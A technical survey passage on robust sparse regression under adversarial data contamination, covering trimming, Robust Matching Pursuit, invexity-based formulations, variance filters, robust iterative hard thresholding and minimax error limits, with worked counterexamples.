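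Yang and colleagues used sparse least trimmed squares to predict the activity of the gene GPA1 from 3,244 markers in 112 yeast samples, treating 11 samples as contaminated. The cross-validated squared error was 0.081, compared with 0.093 for a lasso with one correction per sample, 0.132 for the absolute-error method and 0.137 for the ordinary lasso. The scoring favoured trimming because it left out each method's 11 worst predictions. The selected markers are better evidence for trimming. It chose 30 markers, including seven on the chromosome that carries GPA1, and five of those seven were very close to the gene. The absolute-error method chose 61 markers, but only two were on that chromosome.

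### Trimming products instead of samples

Some of these traps arise because a bad fit determines which samples the loop keeps. Chen and colleagues avoid this by trimming before fitting anything. Their algorithm, Robust Matching Pursuit, works on one feature at a time:

1. For feature j, compute the product x_ij y_i for every sample.
2. Discard the εn products with the largest absolute values, and average the rest.
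3. Do this for all p features, keep the k features with the largest absolute averages, and use those averages as the coefficients.

When the features are independent with mean zero and variance one, the average product of feature j with a clean response is close to β*_j, so averages far from zero suggest relevant features. In the ten-sample example, nine products equal 1 and the tenth is −100, so discarding the product with the largest absolute value leaves an average of 1.

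An adversary can keep false products small enough to survive, but this limits their effect. A false product can remain only if it is no larger than some clean product that the algorithm discarded. The largest clean products are of order √(‖β*‖₂² + σ²) log p, so false samples can shift each average by at most about

ε √(‖β*‖₂² + σ²) log p.

If all k coefficients equal 1 and the noise is moderate, the square root is about √k. The shift must be smaller than the coefficients, so the tolerated contamination is of order 1/(√k log p). For ten relevant features among 4,000, this is about 3.8% if the constant is 1. The result covers full-sample corruption, and the analyst needs only an upper bound on the number of corrupted samples.

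In the simulation with 1,600 clean samples and reversed signs, Robust Matching Pursuit found more of the relevant features than the lasso or the Huber lasso and had a smaller coefficient error, especially with many outliers. The method discards different samples for different features, so it never produces a clean subset. It works even when the adversary spreads errors across the table so that no sample is clean.

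The price is accuracy. Without any corruption, the coefficient error is of order

√(‖β*‖₂² + σ²) × √(k log p / n),

where the lasso has σ in place of the first square root. When the algorithm examines one feature, the other relevant features act as noise, and this remains true if σ is zero. Bhatia and colleagues also point out that even a tiny contamination fraction leaves an error that no amount of data removes, though their own guarantee deals with the easier case of genuine features.

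The method also relies on independent features, because a marker that correlates with a relevant one has a large average product too. This may explain why Robust Matching Pursuit did little better than the lasso on the yeast data, with an error of 0.135. *Robust Sparse Regression under Adversarial Corruption* (Chen, Caramanis and Mannor, 2013) builds the same trimmed products into the lasso and the Dantzig selector, another standard method for sparse regression.

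### Sample weights and a lifted matrix

Barik and Honorio, in *Outlier-robust Estimation of a Sparse Linear Model Using Invexity*, return to the search for a clean subset and claim that one formulation makes it tractable. They start by giving each sample a weight w_i between 0 and 1, requiring the weights to add up to at least m, and minimising

Σ w_i (y_i − ⟨x_i, β⟩)² + λ‖β‖₁.

As explained earlier, fractional weights alone leave the problem as hard as before. The new step is to replace the coefficients with a matrix. Append a 1 to β and multiply the resulting vector by its own transpose to get a (p + 1) × (p + 1) matrix V, which contains every product β_jβ_l, every coefficient β_j and a 1 in the last corner. With one feature,

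V = [β², β; β, 1]  and  D_i = [x_i², −x_iy_i; −x_iy_i, y_i²],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding up gives x_i²β² − 2x_iy_iβ + y_i², which is the squared error. With any number of features, the squared error is likewise a sum ⟨D_i, V⟩ in which each entry of V appears only to the first power.

A matrix built from a single vector in this way has rank one, and the set of such matrices is not convex. Barik and Honorio therefore allow any V that is positive semidefinite (so that uᵀVu ≥ 0 for every vector u) and has a 1 in the last corner. They then minimise

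Σ w_i ⟨D_i, V⟩ + λ‖V‖₁,

where ‖V‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. For fixed weights this problem is convex, but it is still not convex in V and the weights together. It is also large: with 4,000 features, V has 16 million entries.

The main theorem makes the same assumptions about the features as Wainwright's guarantee for the lasso, and it needs a sufficiently wide margin between the errors of clean and corrupted samples under β*. The number of kept samples, m, must be at least of order k³ log² p and must not exceed the number of clean samples. With high probability, according to the theorem, the solution then has these properties:

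- Exactly m samples have weight 1, all of them clean, and the rest have weight 0.
- V has rank one, so the coefficients can be read off its last column.
- Every irrelevant feature has a coefficient of zero, and the coefficient error is at most of order (2 + ‖β*‖₁) σ √(k log p / m).

The estimated support is exactly right if every true coefficient is more than twice the error bound. For k = 10 and p = 4,000, k³ log² p is about 69,000, compared with 177 samples for the lasso on clean data. Barik and Honorio also recommend their method for smaller samples, but they give no guarantee for them.

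They tested it with 50 and 100 features, four of them relevant. The first case had about 530 clean samples and 270 corrupted ones, and the second about 740 and 370, so one third of each dataset was corrupted. As m increased, the share of corrupted samples among those selected fell towards zero, the support came close to the true one, and the coefficient error shrank. The lasso, a lasso with a Huber loss and a method by Chen and colleagues all did much worse.

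Each corrupted sample had features drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and a response drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 5. Such samples do not support any rival model, so this was a much easier test than an adversary would set. Both datasets also had several times more samples than features. All the methods used the same penalty λ, which Barik and Honorio had chosen from the theory for their own method. A random response will sometimes land close to the true model's prediction, so some corrupted samples probably fitted that model better than the worst clean ones. If so, Barik and Honorio's method succeeded without the margin that the theorem requires.

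### Does invexity make the search tractable?

The claim of tractability rests on invexity, a generalisation of convexity. A differentiable function φ is invex if, for any two points s and t, there is a vector η(s, t) such that

φ(s) − φ(t) ≥ ⟨η(s, t), ∇φ(t)⟩.

At a stationary point t, the gradient ∇φ(t) is zero, so the right side is zero and no point s gives a smaller value of φ. Every stationary point is therefore a global minimum. Barik and Honorio give a formula for η and conclude that any solution of the first-order optimality conditions is globally optimal for their problem.

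A small example contradicts this conclusion. It is not from a published paper, but readers can check it by hand. The example is a regression with one feature that always equals 1, so it fits a single constant to the six responses 0, 0.1, 0.2, 10, 10.5 and 11, with m = 3 and no penalty.

| Kept samples | Fitted constant | Total squared error | Largest squared error kept | Smallest squared error dropped |
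|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 98.01 |
| 10, 10.5, 11 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 106.09 |

Both rows satisfy the first-order conditions. In each, the constant is the mean of the kept samples, so small changes to it don't reduce the error to first order. Moving weight from a kept sample to a dropped one would raise the error, because every dropped sample fits much worse. The same holds for the lifted matrix V. A solver that reaches the second row therefore can't improve with a small change, even though its total error is 25 times the minimum.

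The argument fails once the constraints are included. Both derivatives can be zero only if every weight is zero, but the weights must add up to m. The function therefore has no stationary points in the permitted region, and the claim that every stationary point is a global minimum is vacuously true. The solutions lie on the boundary, where the gradient is usually not zero.

The function t − s² has the same defect. Its slope in t is always 1, so it has no stationary points and is invex. But if s must lie between −1 and 2 and t between 0 and 1, it has two local minima, with values of −1 at s = −1 and −4 at s = 2.

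Convex problems avoid this difficulty because η(s, t) is s − t, the direction from one permitted point to another, and the first-order conditions rule out any improvement in that direction. Barik and Honorio's η multiplies the change in each sample's weight by the ratio of its errors at the two points. From the second row of the table towards the first, it would lower the weights of the responses 10 and 11 by 392 and 475, while raising those of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 by less than 0.001 in total. For the response 10.5, the ratio is undefined because its error is zero. These changes are not permitted, because the weights must stay between 0 and 1 and add up to 3.

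The problem affects the main theorem as well as the search. The theorem's proof constructs a solution with m clean samples and the correct support, shows that it satisfies the first-order conditions, and infers from invexity that it is the global minimum. Without that inference, the proof shows only that there is a good solution where an algorithm could stop. The algorithm might stop elsewhere, and the global minimum might be wrong.

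The six responses also illustrate the second possibility. Suppose the three near 10.5 are clean, with a true constant of 10.5, and the three near zero are corrupted. The corrupted samples fit the truth far worse than the clean ones, by a margin of more than 105, but the global minimum keeps all three of them because they lie closer together. Repeating the pattern with thousands of samples would not change this. The lifted version is therefore still vulnerable to the rival-model attack that Barik and Honorio describe for their first formulation.

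Their advice on choosing m makes this failure more likely in large datasets. They recommend an m of order k³ log² p, which does not grow with n. With k = 10, p = 4,000 and a constant of 1, m is about 69,000. If 10% of a million samples are corrupted, there are 100,000 corrupted samples, enough to fill the whole subset with samples that fit a rival model exactly. A larger m would prevent this, but not Chen and colleagues' attack on exhaustive search.

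The margin is still useful when an estimate is close to β*, though finding such an estimate is hard. If each sample's squared error under the estimate differs from its value at β* by less than half the margin, every clean sample still fits better than every corrupted one, so one round of trimming keeps only clean samples.

### Recent claims about local optima

Two papers from 2026 continue this line of work. The abstract of *Robust Estimation of a Sparse Linear Model* (Maurya, Barik and Honorio, 2026) describes another non-convex version of the lasso, with theoretical guarantees and a focus on finding the support. It handles corruption from heavy-tailed distributions, which produce occasional very large values, as long as a few of their moments are finite. The abstract also reports that the method did better than the lasso and several robust variants in experiments.

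The second paper, *Provable Guarantees For Robust Feature Selection in Sparse Linear Models in High-Dimensions* (Maurya, Barik and Honorio, 2026), claims stronger guarantees for a trimmed maximum likelihood estimator with a lasso penalty. For linear regression with Gaussian noise, this estimator amounts to sparse least trimmed squares. According to the abstract, every local optimum comes within logarithmic factors of the minimax error, even when an adversary arbitrarily corrupts a constant fraction of samples, including their features. The method reportedly also recovers the support efficiently, with a number of samples that grows only logarithmically in p, and needs only a finite fourth moment for the noise. It also covers logistic regression.

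A direct calculation shows that no guarantee can cover every local optimum when features can be corrupted without restriction. Such a guarantee would have removed the need for a good starting point or a global search. For the calculation, take independent standard Gaussian features, ten relevant coefficients equal to 1, almost no noise, plenty of samples and 10% contamination. In every corrupted sample, the adversary sets each relevant feature to 1.1 and the response to −11, and draws the other features as usual. Suppose the current estimate gives each relevant feature a coefficient of −0.43.

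1. The estimate predicts about −4.8 for a corrupted sample, so each of them misses by about 6.2.

2. The error on a clean sample is 1.43 times the sum of its ten relevant features. About 11% of clean samples miss by more than 7.2.

3. Keeping the best 90% of all samples therefore discards those clean samples and retains every corrupted one.

4. Refitting to the kept samples gives coefficients of −0.43 again, so trimming stops there.

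The estimate has the right support but the wrong signs. Its coefficient error is about 4.5, while the minimax error would be close to zero because there is almost no noise. A limit on ‖β‖₁ would not exclude this solution, since its coefficients are smaller than the true ones. The corrupted feature values are ordinary, and the response is 3.5 standard deviations from zero, which happens in about one clean sample in 2,000.

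At lower contamination, the adversary needs larger values. With 1% of samples corrupted, the same attack requires values above about 11 in the relevant features, which simple screening would catch when k is 10. For any fixed contamination fraction, some large enough value works, so a valid theorem must limit the size of the corrupted feature values, remove suspicious ones first, or confine the search to a region around β*. The abstract mentions none of these conditions and gives no number for the tolerated fraction.

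Guarantees of this kind do exist for related problems. *Outlier-Robust Sparse Estimation via Non-Convex Optimization* gives non-convex formulations for estimating a sparse mean and for sparse principal component analysis, which looks for a high-variance direction involving few features. Any approximate stationary point of these formulations is close to the best possible estimate, so standard gradient methods can find a good one.

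In the regression example, the features contain evidence of corruption that trimming doesn't use. The square of the sum of the ten relevant features should average 10, but the corrupted samples raise that average to about 21. An analyst who knew which ten features to add would notice this immediately, but there are about 3 × 10²⁹ ways to choose ten features from 4,000.

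## Can a method succeed without deciding which samples are clean?

A method can estimate the coefficients accurately without deciding which samples are clean. One such method is a filter, which removes or downweights samples until the remaining averages and variances look like those of clean data. It looks for signs of corruption that trimming does not use, such as a sum of features that varies too much. It can stop while some corrupted samples remain, because samples that leave the variances normal can add only limited error to the coefficients.

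### Harmful outliers inflate the variance

Suppose that a quantity has variance 1 among the clean samples, and that the 5% of samples that are corrupted shift its average by 0.5. Their own average must then be 10 units from the clean average, because 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The variance of the whole dataset is therefore at least

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 5.7,

which is nearly 5 more than it should be. If the corrupted samples all lie only 1 unit away, the variance is 0.9975. A filter that checks variances would not notice them, but they shift the average by only 0.05.

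In general, if a share ε of the samples shifts the average by δ, the variance is at least (1 − ε)(1 + δ²/ε). Once a filter has brought the variance down to 1 + λ or less, the remaining shift satisfies

δ² ≤ ε(λ + ε)/(1 − ε).

At 5% contamination, the shift is at most 0.24 if the variance is at most 2, and at most 0.07 if the variance is at most 1.05. This calculation assumes all the clean samples remain, but the adversary or the filter may have deleted some. Losing clean samples adds an error of similar size. For example, deleting the largest 5% of standard Gaussian values moves the average of the rest by 0.11.

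With many features, the filter has to check combinations of them. A sparse direction is a weighted sum of at most k features whose squared coefficients add up to 1. *Outlier-Robust Sparse Estimation via Non-Convex Optimization* formulates sparse mean estimation as choosing sample weights that make the largest weighted variance in any sparse direction as small as possible. The sample weights must add up to 1, and each can be at most 1/((1 − ε)n). With the weights chosen this way, the weighted average is close to the true mean, regardless of which samples receive the weight.

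The restriction to sparse directions is essential when p exceeds n. With 1,600 clean samples and 4,000 independent standard Gaussian features, some combination of all the features has a variance of about 6.7 by chance. A filter that checked every direction would therefore detect contamination that isn't there. But finding the sparse direction with the largest variance is NP-hard, so practical filters use a substitute that is easier to compute.

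### Regression as a series of averages

The variance argument applies to averages, so the learner needs to express regression in terms of averages. For sample i, the gradient of half the squared error is

g_i = x_i (⟨x_i, β⟩ − y_i).

A sample's gradient has one entry per feature, which is the rate at which the sample's error grows as that feature's coefficient increases. If the clean features are independent with mean zero and variance one, the clean gradients average β − β*, the current estimate minus the true coefficients. Subtracting that average from β would give β* in one step.

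Balakrishnan, Du, Li and Singh used the simplest case in 2017. At β = 0 the gradient is −y_i x_i, so the clean products y_i x_i average β*. According to Liu and colleagues, a robust sparse average of these products has a coefficient error of order

ε (‖β*‖₂ + σ),

up to logarithmic factors, and requires about k² log p / ε² samples. The error grows with the coefficients because larger coefficients make the responses, and therefore the products, more variable. If ten coefficients equal 10 and 5% of the samples are corrupted, ε‖β*‖₂ is about 1.6, even when the clean responses contain no noise.

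### Robust iterative hard thresholding

Liu and colleagues remove this dependence by averaging again at each new estimate. Their algorithm, which dates from a 2018 preprint, is a robust version of iterative hard thresholding:

1. Divide the samples into T batches and set all coefficients to zero.
2. For every sample in the next batch, compute the gradient g_i at the current estimate β.
3. Compute a robust sparse average Ĝ of these gradients.
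4. Replace β with β − ηĜ. The step size η is 1 for independent features with variance one.
5. Keep the k′ coefficients with the largest absolute values and set the others to zero. Return to step 2 until the batches run out.

For independent features, k′ can equal k. For correlated features, let c be the largest variance in any direction divided by the smallest. The theorem then uses k′ = c²k, so the estimate may include more features than the true model.

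Only step 3 has to deal with corruption. One way to carry it out is the following filter, where k̃ = k + k′:

1. Average the gradients and keep the 2k̃ largest entries in absolute value. Call the result Ĝ.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of the gradients around Ĝ.
3. Find the matrix H that maximises the sum of the entrywise products of H and the covariance matrix. H must be positive semidefinite, its diagonal entries must add up to 1, and the absolute values of all its entries must add up to at most k̃.
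4. If the maximum is below a threshold, return Ĝ.
5. Otherwise, give each sample the score (g_i − Ĝ)ᵀH(g_i − Ĝ). Remove one sample at random, with probability proportional to its score, and return to step 1.

The third step is a convex problem. For every k̃-sparse direction v, the matrix H = vvᵀ is permitted, and it makes the sum in step 3 equal to the variance along v. The maximum is therefore at least the variance along any k̃-sparse direction, so if the maximum is small, the variance is small in all of them.

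Liu and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, the clean samples account for at most a quarter of the total score whenever the maximum exceeds the threshold. Each sample the filter removes is then corrupted with probability at least 3/4. With high probability, the filter stops within about 1.5εn removals, or 750 if 5% of 10,000 samples are corrupted.

The earlier trap for trimming shows how this works. In it, 10% of the samples have 1.1 in each of the ten relevant features and a response of −11. At β = 0, the ordinary average of the gradients is 0.31 on each relevant feature, so an ordinary step would make all ten coefficients negative instead of moving them towards 1. But the clean gradients have a variance of 20 along the sparse direction that weights those ten features equally, while the full set has a variance of about 172. The corrupted 10% of samples account for about 81% of the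 total score in this direction.

### Why the errors do not accumulate

Each round introduces an error in the average gradient, and one might expect these errors to add up. They do not, because the gradients vary less as the estimate improves. Let D be the current coefficient error. For independent standard Gaussian features, the covariance matrix of the clean gradients is

(D² + σ²)I + (β − β*)(β − β*)ᵀ,

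where I is the identity matrix. The variance in any direction lies between D² + σ² and 2D² + σ². Corrupted gradients must stay within a similar range to escape the filter, so they can do less damage as D shrinks.

In the same example, suppose an early round leaves every relevant coefficient at 0.8. The variance of the clean gradients along the equal-weight direction has fallen from 20 to 0.8, but the corrupted gradients have moved farther away because a better model fits their false responses worse. Even one corrupted sample in a thousand would now add 4.8 to the variance. Corrupted samples that the filter misses in one round can therefore become easier to detect in the next.

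The final step of each round, which keeps the k largest coefficients, can also increase the distance from β*, but by a factor of at most 1.62. Altogether, the new coefficient error is at most q(D + σ), where q is small when ε is small. Repeating this bound gives a limit of

qσ/(1 − q).

If q = 0.2 and the initial error is 10σ, the bound falls to 2.2σ, 0.64σ, 0.33σ and 0.27σ over four rounds and then approaches 0.25σ. Each round shrinks the old error before adding new error, so the final error is of the same order as the error from a single robust average near β*.

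Without noise, the error approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, even though the contamination fraction stays fixed. Liu and colleagues believed this to be the first polynomial-time guarantee of exact recovery for sparse equations when an adversary can corrupt a constant fraction of whole samples. Recovery is exact only in the limit, and the theorem requires a fresh batch of samples for each round. The researchers think the separate batches are needed for their proof rather than for the algorithm.

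### Accuracy, computing time and experiments

The filter's threshold is a constant times D² + σ², so it detects only variances that are several times too large. By the variance argument, this leaves a coefficient error of order σ√ε, up to logarithmic factors. The method needs about k² log p / ε samples per round.

Liu and colleagues also analyse a more accurate method, which subtracts the expected covariance matrix before looking for excess variance. It adjusts the sample weights until the excess is at most of order ε(D² + σ²), which reduces the final error to order σε, again up to logarithms. At 5% contamination, this order is 0.05σ before constants, compared with 0.22σ for the filter. The more accurate method needs about k² log p / ε² samples per round. It uses the ellipsoid algorithm, a general procedure for convex problems, and must solve a problem like the filter's third step on the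 order of p² times. With 4,000 features, that is about 16 million times, whereas the filter solves it at most about 1.5εn times.

The 2017 paper by Balakrishnan and colleagues had already used the ellipsoid method for sparse means, but Liu and colleagues found an error in its proof. The convex problem can miss sparse directions with too little variance, contrary to the proof's claim that it detects every sparse direction whose variance is far from its expected value. Liu and colleagues give a counterexample with two equally weighted points, (2.5, 0) and (0, 0), and an expected variance of 1 in each coordinate. The problem detects an excess of 0.56 in the first coordinate but misses the deficit of 1 in the second. Their corrected proof uses only excess variance, which is enough because harmful outliers raise the variance.

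The ellipsoid method needs the correlations between features to subtract the expected covariance. The filter doesn't need them if each feature correlates with only a few others. If every row of the features' covariance matrix has at most s nonzero entries, the average gradient has at most s(k + k′) nonzero entries, and the filter searches for directions with that many features. Its error is still of order σ√ε, but it needs about s² times as many samples. Both methods also use thresholds that depend on σ and the current D, and the researchers say their results seem to require this information.

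Liu and colleagues tested the filter on regression problems with 500 features, of which five were relevant and had coefficients of +1 or −1. The corrupted samples had random features of +1 or −1 and responses generated from the true coefficients with their signs reversed. The error fell by a roughly constant factor per round before levelling off. With 10% contamination and no noise, it reached the limit of numerical precision. The results were nearly the same when neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.37 and more distant ones had almost none.

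Other experiments tested the filter on its own, with 10%, 15% and 20% contamination. The outliers were as long as the true mean and at right angles to it, so simple pruning could not easily remove them. The squared error, divided by ε and the squared length of the true mean, stayed almost constant as the number of features and the sparsity varied, as the theorem predicts. These tests support the predicted scaling but did not include competing methods or an adversary who adapted to the filter.

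A later algorithm for sparse means, in *Outlier-Robust Sparse Estimation via Non-Convex Optimization*, reduces the computation by replacing the convex problem with gradient steps on the sample weights, which require only basic matrix operations. Its objective measures how far the weighted covariance matrix is from the identity. Moving the weights a small distance towards equal weights on the clean samples mixes the current covariance matrix with that of the clean samples in the same proportion, apart from a small extra term. If the current weights are bad, this move reduces the objective, so the algorithm cannot stop there. In trimming, by contrast, the same move can increase the objective. The guarantee does not transfer directly to regression, where the covariance matrix of the clean gradients is not the identity and changes in every round.

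### Removing the last logarithm

The ellipsoid method's error is σε times a logarithmic factor. *Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) removes this factor, which brings the error within a constant factor of the minimax error. The result assumes independent standard Gaussian features, Gaussian noise and Huber's model, in which the adversary cannot delete clean samples. The algorithm needs about k² log p / ε² samples, times a power of log(1/ε), and succeeds with probability at least 0.9.

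The logarithm arises because clean data contain some large values too. Suppose that 5% of the samples are corrupted and all lie 1.96 standard deviations from the mean in the same direction. The overall variance is then 1.13 instead of 1, which is a sign of corruption. But 5% of clean Gaussian samples lie at least as far from the mean, so a cutoff at 1.96 would discard about as many clean samples as corrupted ones. A filter that keeps those clean samples must also keep the corrupted ones, which shift the mean by 0.098 instead of 0.05.

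Diakonikolas and colleagues look for excess variance in about log(1/ε) separate groups of features at once. If the corrupted samples lie 1.96 standard deviations from the mean in three independent directions, their squared distances add up to 11.5, a total that fewer than 1% of clean samples exceed. The filter can therefore remove the corrupted samples while losing few clean ones. If the excess variance is confined to fewer groups, the algorithm sets those features aside and estimates their means with a robust method that does not rely on sparsity. This is feasible because the groups contain only about k² features, up to logarithmic factors. For the other features, the algorithm uses the weighted average.

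To apply this to regression, the algorithm looks at samples with similar responses. Let σ_y² = σ² + ‖β*‖₂² be the variance of a clean response. Among clean samples with response a, the features are Gaussian with mean

(a/σ_y²) β*.

The regression thus becomes a problem of estimating a sparse mean:

1. Start from an estimate by Liu and colleagues' method and subtract its predictions from the responses, so that the remaining coefficients are small.
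2. Estimate σ_y and choose a at random between −σ_y and σ_y.
3. Keep the samples whose responses are within σ_y/log(1/ε) of a.
4. Compute a robust sparse mean of their features and multiply it by σ_y²/a.
5. Add the coefficients from the starting estimate.

For example, if only feature 1 matters, with a coefficient of 1, and σ = 1, then σ_y² = 2. Among clean samples with a response of 1, feature 1 averages 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives the correct coefficient. Because a is chosen at random, the adversary cannot concentrate the false responses in the chosen range.

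The theorem assumes that ‖β*‖₂ is at most a constant times σ. The starting estimate makes this assumption unnecessary, but the required number of samples then grows with log(‖β*‖₂/(εσ)).

The practical gain may be small, because the factor log(1/ε) is about 3 at 5% contamination and 4.6 at 1%, and differences between the theorems' unspecified constants could outweigh it. The improvement also depends on the features being Gaussian. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that for the wider class of sub-Gaussian distributions, whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, no method of estimating a mean can avoid a factor of √log(1/ε), even with unlimited computing.

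### Correlated features and heavy tails

If the feature correlations are unknown, a filter can't compare the variance in a direction with its exact expected value. *Robust Sparse Regression with Non-Isotropic Designs* (Liu and Novikov, 2024) handles general correlations, as long as the largest variance in any direction is at most a constant times the smallest. The method filters the features first and then fits a weighted Huber loss with a lasso penalty. The filter limits the huge feature values that make the Huber lasso fail on its own, and the Huber loss limits the effect of the false responses that remain.

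Liu and Novikov prove that the error is of order σ√ε with about k² log p / ε samples. They also prove that it falls to order σε^(3/4) with about k⁴ log p / ε³ samples and stronger assumptions about the features. They measure the error by the square root of the prediction error, which here is within a constant factor of the coefficient error.

These powers of ε come from the limits that the filter puts on the features. Under the Huber loss, a sample's pull on the coefficients in any direction is at most a constant times σ times the size of its features in that direction. Suppose 5% of the samples are corrupted (ε = 0.05) and all have the same feature value in some direction. If the filter keeps the average square of the features in that direction at or below 1, the shared value is at most 1/√0.05 ≈ 4.5. Taking the constant as 1, the corrupted samples then contribute at most 0.05 × 4.5σ ≈ 0.22σ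 to the average pull. If the filter also keeps the average fourth power below 3, its value for a standard Gaussian, the shared value is at most (3/0.05)^(1/4) ≈ 2.8, and the maximum contribution falls to 0.14σ. The first limit on the contribution scales as √ε and the second as ε^(3/4).

With k = 10, p = 4,000, 5% contamination and constants set to 1, roughly halving the error takes about 40,000 times as many samples. The first formula gives about 17,000 samples and the second, which has the smaller error, gives about 660 million.

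The first guarantee also allows heavy-tailed features. It requires a bounded third moment (the average cubed absolute value) in every direction and a bounded fourth moment for each feature. The second guarantee requires a bounded eighth moment for each feature and a fourth-moment bound that the sum-of-squares method can verify. Gaussian features satisfy all these conditions.

In both cases, the noise must be independent of the features, but only 1% of its values need to be at most σ in absolute value. This allows even Cauchy noise, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The adversary can also replace εn whole samples. Liu and Novikov report that an earlier estimator for heavy-tailed features achieved the same σ√ε error but needed about k² + ‖β*‖₁⁴/k² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten nonzero coefficients, the second term is 100 if each equals 1 and a million if each equals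 10.

*Outlier Robust and Sparse Estimation of Linear Regression Coefficients* (Sasai and Fujisawa, 2025) also studies heavy-tailed noise with adversarial outliers in both the features and the noise. It reports sharper error bounds under weaker assumptions than earlier work on similar problems. The improvement comes partly from generic chaining, a technique for bounding the largest random fluctuation across a family of averages.

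The table compares the main guarantees for whole-sample corruption. It omits constants and most logarithmic factors, and the sample sizes for Liu and colleagues are per round.

| Method | Clean features | Samples | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balakrishnan and colleagues | Independent Gaussian | k² log p / ε² | ε(‖β*‖₂ + σ) |
| Liu and colleagues, ellipsoid | Independent Gaussian | k² log p / ε² | σε |
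| Liu and colleagues, filter | Gaussian, at most s nonzero covariances per row | s²k² log p / ε | σ√ε |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues (Huber's model only) | Independent Gaussian | k² log p / ε² | σε, with no logarithm |
| Liu and Novikov, first guarantee | Correlated, possibly heavy-tailed | k² log p / ε | σ√ε |
| Liu and Novikov, second guarantee | Correlated, with verifiable fourth moments | k⁴ log p / ε³ | σε^(3/4) |

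All of these results assume that the clean samples are independent. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (2026) point out in *RobustLDS* that researchers know less about dependent data, such as a time series in which each observation helps to predict the next. In such a series, one corrupted observation affects two regression samples, because it is the response in one and supplies the features in the next. They prove an error bound for a method that estimates the corruption along with the coefficients, but the bound assumes that the adversary chooses which times to corrupt without looking at the data.

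### What the weights reveal about individual samples

These methods return coefficients, and some also return sample weights, but none returns a certified list of clean samples. A low weight is only weak evidence that a sample is corrupted. In Liu and colleagues' filter, up to a quarter of the removals may be expected to be of clean samples. Diakonikolas and colleagues' filter lowers each sample's weight in proportion to its score instead of removing samples at random. It guarantees that clean samples lose at most about 3ε/log(1/ε) of their total weight, where ε is the fraction of contaminated samples. At 1% contamination, this limit is 0.65%. With 10,000 samples, the loss could still equal the full weight of about 65 clean samples, compared with 100 corrupted samples in the data.

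A corrupted sample can keep its full weight. If all the corrupted samples lie 1 standard deviation from the mean in the same direction, the variance stays normal and the filter removes nothing. Robust iterative hard thresholding restarts the filter in every round with new gradients, so if the analyst reuses the data, the filter may remove a sample in one round and keep it in another. An analyst who wants to identify false records, for example to investigate fraud, would have to check the suspect records by other means.

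## What does robustness cost in accuracy, samples and computing time?

Some of a filter's error, of order σε, would remain even with unlimited computing time and infinitely many samples. The rest comes from using a fast algorithm. Fast methods can come close to the unavoidable error when the features are independent, but they appear to need about k times as many samples as slow methods.

### The error that no method avoids

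Take independent standard Gaussian features, noise with σ = 1 and 5% contamination under Huber's model. Let P₁ and P₂ be the distributions of clean samples for two coefficient vectors at distance D from each other. Suppose that the adversary can find distributions Q₁ and Q₂ for the false samples such that

(1 − ε)P₁ + εQ₁ = (1 − ε)P₂ + εQ₂.

The data then have the same distribution whichever vector is true, so no number of samples can reveal which one it is.

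Such Q₁ and Q₂ exist whenever P₁ and P₂ are close enough in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The limit, which Gao (2017), in *Robust Regression via Mutivariate Regression Depth*, takes from earlier work with Chen and Ren, is ε/(1 − ε), or 0.0526 at 5% contamination. The largest D within this limit follows from a short calculation:

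1. Let h be the difference between the two vectors. For a given x, the two response distributions are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and their means differ by |⟨x, h⟩|. Their total variation distance is 2Φ(|⟨x, h⟩|/2) − 1, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value is below t.

2. Over random features, ⟨x, h⟩ is Gaussian with standard deviation D. The average of the distance in step 1 is (2/π) arctan(D/2).

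3. Setting this average equal to 0.0526 gives D = 2 tan(0.0827) ≈ 0.166.

The adversary can therefore make two vectors about 0.17 apart indistinguishable, however large n is. Any estimate is at least 0.083 from one of them, so no method can guarantee a smaller error. These distances scale with the noise level σ.

The same calculation also shows a limit on support recovery. Suppose one relevant feature has a coefficient of 0.117σ. Moving this coefficient to an irrelevant feature produces a coefficient vector only 0.165σ from the original, so the adversary can hide which of the two features matters.

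An adversary who can also delete clean samples does more damage. If the total variation distance between P₁ and P₂ is at most 0.1, the adversary can turn both into the same intermediate distribution by replacing 5% of the samples. This raises the distance between indistinguishable vectors to about 0.32σ.

With finite data, there is also the ordinary error of sparse regression. Gao proves that the minimax error is of order

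σ ( √(k log(p/k)/n) + ε ).

For 10,000 features, 30 of them relevant, and 5% contamination, the two terms are equal at about 70,000 samples if the constants are 1. Random error dominates with fewer samples, and additional data barely reduce the error once there are many more.

### Regression depth

Gao attains this rate with regression depth, a measure that Rousseeuw and Hubert introduced. The depth of a candidate β is the smallest value, over directions u, of the share of samples with

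⟨x_i, u⟩ (y_i − ⟨x_i, β⟩) ≥ 0.

In the sparse version, u ranges over all nonzero vectors with at most 2k nonzero entries, and the estimate is the k-sparse β with the greatest depth.

With a single feature, the condition is that the ratio y_i/x_i is at least β if u is positive, and at most β if u is negative. The deepest slope is therefore the median ratio. In the ten-sample example, nine ratios are 1 and the corrupted sample at (10, −10) has a ratio of −1, so the deepest slope is 1. The corrupted sample's large feature value gives it no extra influence, because depth only counts samples.

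The same counting works with many features. At the true coefficients, the errors of clean samples are pure noise, so half of these samples satisfy the condition in every direction. Now take a candidate β at distance D from β* and choose u = β − β*, which has at most 2k nonzero entries. For independent standard Gaussian features, the share of clean samples that satisfy the condition falls to ½ − arctan(D/σ)/π. The corrupted samples can add at most ε to the depth of this candidate, while the depth of β* is at least (1 − ε)/2. The candidate can therefore be deeper than β* only if

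arctan(D/σ) ≤ πε/(1 − ε).

At 5% contamination, this gives D ≤ 0.167σ. With unlimited data, the bound for depth is about twice 0.083σ, the lower limit for any method.

Gao's theorem adds the random error from having only n samples, which he controls for all candidates and directions at once. The theorem requires no limit on the size of β*, and its bound on prediction error does not worsen when features are correlated. But nobody knows how to compute the estimate quickly. There are about 3.6 × 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 features from 10,000, and computing the depth of even one candidate involves minimizing over all directions with up to 60 features.

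### Why fast methods need more samples

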